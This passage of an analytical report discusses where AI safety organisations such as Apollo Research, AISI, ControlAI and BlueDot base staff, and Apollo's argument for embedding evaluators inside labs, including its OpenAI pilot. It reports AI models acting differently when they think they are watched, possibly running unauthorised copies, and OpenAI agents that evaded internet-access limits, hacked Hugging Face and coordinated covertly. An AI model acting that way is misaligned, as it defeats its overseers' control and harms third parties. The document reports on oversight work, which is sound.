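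Apollo Research doesn't seem to have published a headcount for either city since the middle of the year, when it had about 35 people in London and the rest of Europe. Its *Careers at Apollo* page describes most staff as based in London or San Francisco, without giving numbers. If the European headcount hasn't changed and the San Francisco office has reached ten, a little over a fifth of these staff now work in California, up from about 8 per cent in May. That would be fast growth, but most of the company would still be in Europe.

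Apollo prefers people to work together in person. Staff can choose when to work from home, but they come to the office regularly, with more flexibility while they are relocating. A Californian recruit therefore can't join the London team and work permanently from home. To hire people who are settled in the Bay Area, Apollo needs an office there, which may be as important a reason for the expansion as being near the labs.

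The company also offers to transfer staff between countries. The usual American visa for a transfer, the L-1, has no lottery, but the employee must already have worked for the company abroad for at least a year. A German researcher who can't get an H-1B could therefore join Apollo in London and move to San Francisco later. This makes London more attractive to people who eventually want to live in California, but it could also mean that some of the London office's best staff stay only until they can transfer.

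Apollo had a clearer purpose for its Washington office, which it planned to open in June 2026 to explain scheming and loss of control to officials, particularly those who deal with government procurement and national security. Apollo's list of posts doesn't include an announcement of the opening, so the exact date is uncertain. In September Marius Hobbhahn testified to the US Senate about AI systems that hide their intentions. His testimony shows that Apollo had found an audience in Washington, though not that he needed an office there, since senators also invite witnesses from abroad.

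### Apollo's case for working inside the labs

In late September 2026, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that outsiders can't assess safety properly if they see only the finished model shortly before its release. It said they need to work inside the lab, with the same access as employees. This argument seems to undermine the company's own location.

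Apollo gave three reasons. First, some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, long before release. A misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or interfere with the training of its successor. Second, safety depends on the company's procedures as well as the model, such as whether it monitors every place it uses the model and how staff respond when they see something alarming. Third, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo had already found that models appear better aligned when they are reasoning about whether someone is overseeing them.

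It could also point to a recent case in which OpenAI's agents, during internal testing, got around limits on their internet access and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the agents coordinating over several days on an unauthorised message board. Testing the final version of a model before release would have come too late to catch this.

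Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI to investigate. Working on site let them get much further than an outsider would have, but they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, as Charnock and colleagues note. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Apollo has an interest in the argument, because it had spent the previous couple of months preparing to become an embedded evaluator and would get more work if more labs accepted the idea. But Charnock and colleagues, who don't run evaluations for a living, reached much the same conclusion, and the point about internal use is hard to dispute after the Hugging Face attack.

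If Apollo is right, some of its staff have to work wherever the labs keep their most sensitive work. By September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to host embedded evaluators, and both companies are based in San Francisco. Both are also expanding their London offices, so an evaluator could in principle sit with the staff there. Whether that would be enough depends on which systems a lab makes available in London. Being there probably wouldn't help much in an investigation if the people who ran the training were in San Francisco, where it is night for most of the London working day.

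A London researcher can fly in for a week-long assessment at OpenAI, but Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work in the labs continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Evaluators doing that would have to live nearby. If Apollo kept six people at OpenAI and six at Anthropic, it would need twelve people living in or near San Francisco, more than the minimum it was aiming for by the end of 2026.

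None of this requires the rest of Apollo to move. The people who design tests, analyse results or write about European law could stay in London. The time difference would even help them, since they could look at the day's data while their colleagues slept, provided the lab let the data leave its offices. That is a serious condition, because the London staff would have less to do as a lab kept more of its information inside.

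### The OpenAI pilot

The first real trial began in November. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team of six would spend four months at OpenAI. It would look for evidence that training rewards models for subverting human control, that tests can provoke this behaviour, that it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and that the reasoning behind it is detectable.

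The team of six was twice the size of Apollo's San Francisco staff in May. Either the office had grown by November or some of the team came from London, and Apollo didn't say which. British and German visitors can normally spend only 90 days in the US without a visa, so bringing people from London for four months would take some planning.

The pilot's terms also show that being near a lab helps evaluators little without the lab's permission. NPR reported that Apollo's team may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts them, they have to tell the company before discussing anything important. Von Arx also complained that none of the four groups could see OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

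Apollo can't publish something an OpenAI employee has told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may report the refusal. These rules remove much of the benefit an evaluator would hope to get from meeting employees socially in San Francisco, and may make those conversations awkward.

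Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily invited credible evaluators, but thought the pilot fell well short of the "employee-level access" that Sam Altman had promised on 12 September. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to what an employee can see. Its staff will spend six weeks onsite from early December, using OpenAI's devices and a temporary workspace.

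By early December Apollo was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought the restrictions might keep Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if labs ignore their findings. All of these depend on the labs, so an office in San Francisco can't solve the problem. For now, a well-drafted contract would probably help Apollo more than extra office space in San Francisco, though it may need some space there to be offered the contract.

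### AISI, ControlAI and BlueDot in America

AISI went to San Francisco before Apollo did, announcing its office there in 2024, when it was still young and had easy access to ministers in London. Working with its American counterpart is the least convincing of the reasons AISI gave, because the counterpart belongs to a federal agency in Maryland. San Francisco was an odd base for that work, although its time difference with Maryland is three hours, compared with London's five. Recruitment and the research community better explain the choice of city.

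AISI has less need to be near the labs than Apollo does, because it is part of the British government, and a company that wants to stay on good terms with Britain has a reason to answer its emails. If AISI still found it worthwhile to put people in San Francisco, a small London company without government authority has a stronger reason to do the same.

ControlAI went to Washington rather than the Bay Area, and Leahy leads its American work there. ControlAI says that since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and congressional staff on the danger of superintelligence, and helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to their representatives. Most of the companies it wants to stop are in the Bay Area, but it is asking legislators to stop them. Being near OpenAI would do little to help the campaign, since OpenAI would presumably never support it.

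BlueDot has come closest to relocating fully. It planned to open in San Francisco in the first quarter of 2026, but in April a recruiter was still looking for someone to build the headquarters (BlueDot Impact, 2026). The advertised salary had risen from $150,000–$225,000 in an earlier advertisement to $180,000–$250,000.

The person BlueDot Impact hired would also work with immigration lawyers, so that founders from abroad could join its entrepreneurs' programme. BlueDot could have hosted them in London, where it already had staff and an office and where many of them would have found it easier to get a visa, but it was willing to pay lawyers to bring them to San Francisco. Its online courses can't have been the reason for the move, because students can take them from anywhere.

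### Organisations moving towards London

Bay Area organisations that expanded to London have mostly added offices there rather than relocated. MATS started in Berkeley and added London, and OpenAI and Anthropic are enlarging their London offices. 80,000 Hours did move back from the Bay Area, but before any of the organisations in the London cluster existed. No established AI safety organisation is known to have moved its whole staff from the Bay Area to London since 2022. FAR.AI opened its first office abroad in Singapore rather than London.

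This is an unfair measure of London's appeal, since few organisations of any kind move their whole staff across an ocean, but it does suggest that groups already in Berkeley don't feel they are missing much. METR can send people to London for a week when it wants to see British officials, and can meet some of them across the bay now that AISI has opened a San Francisco office.
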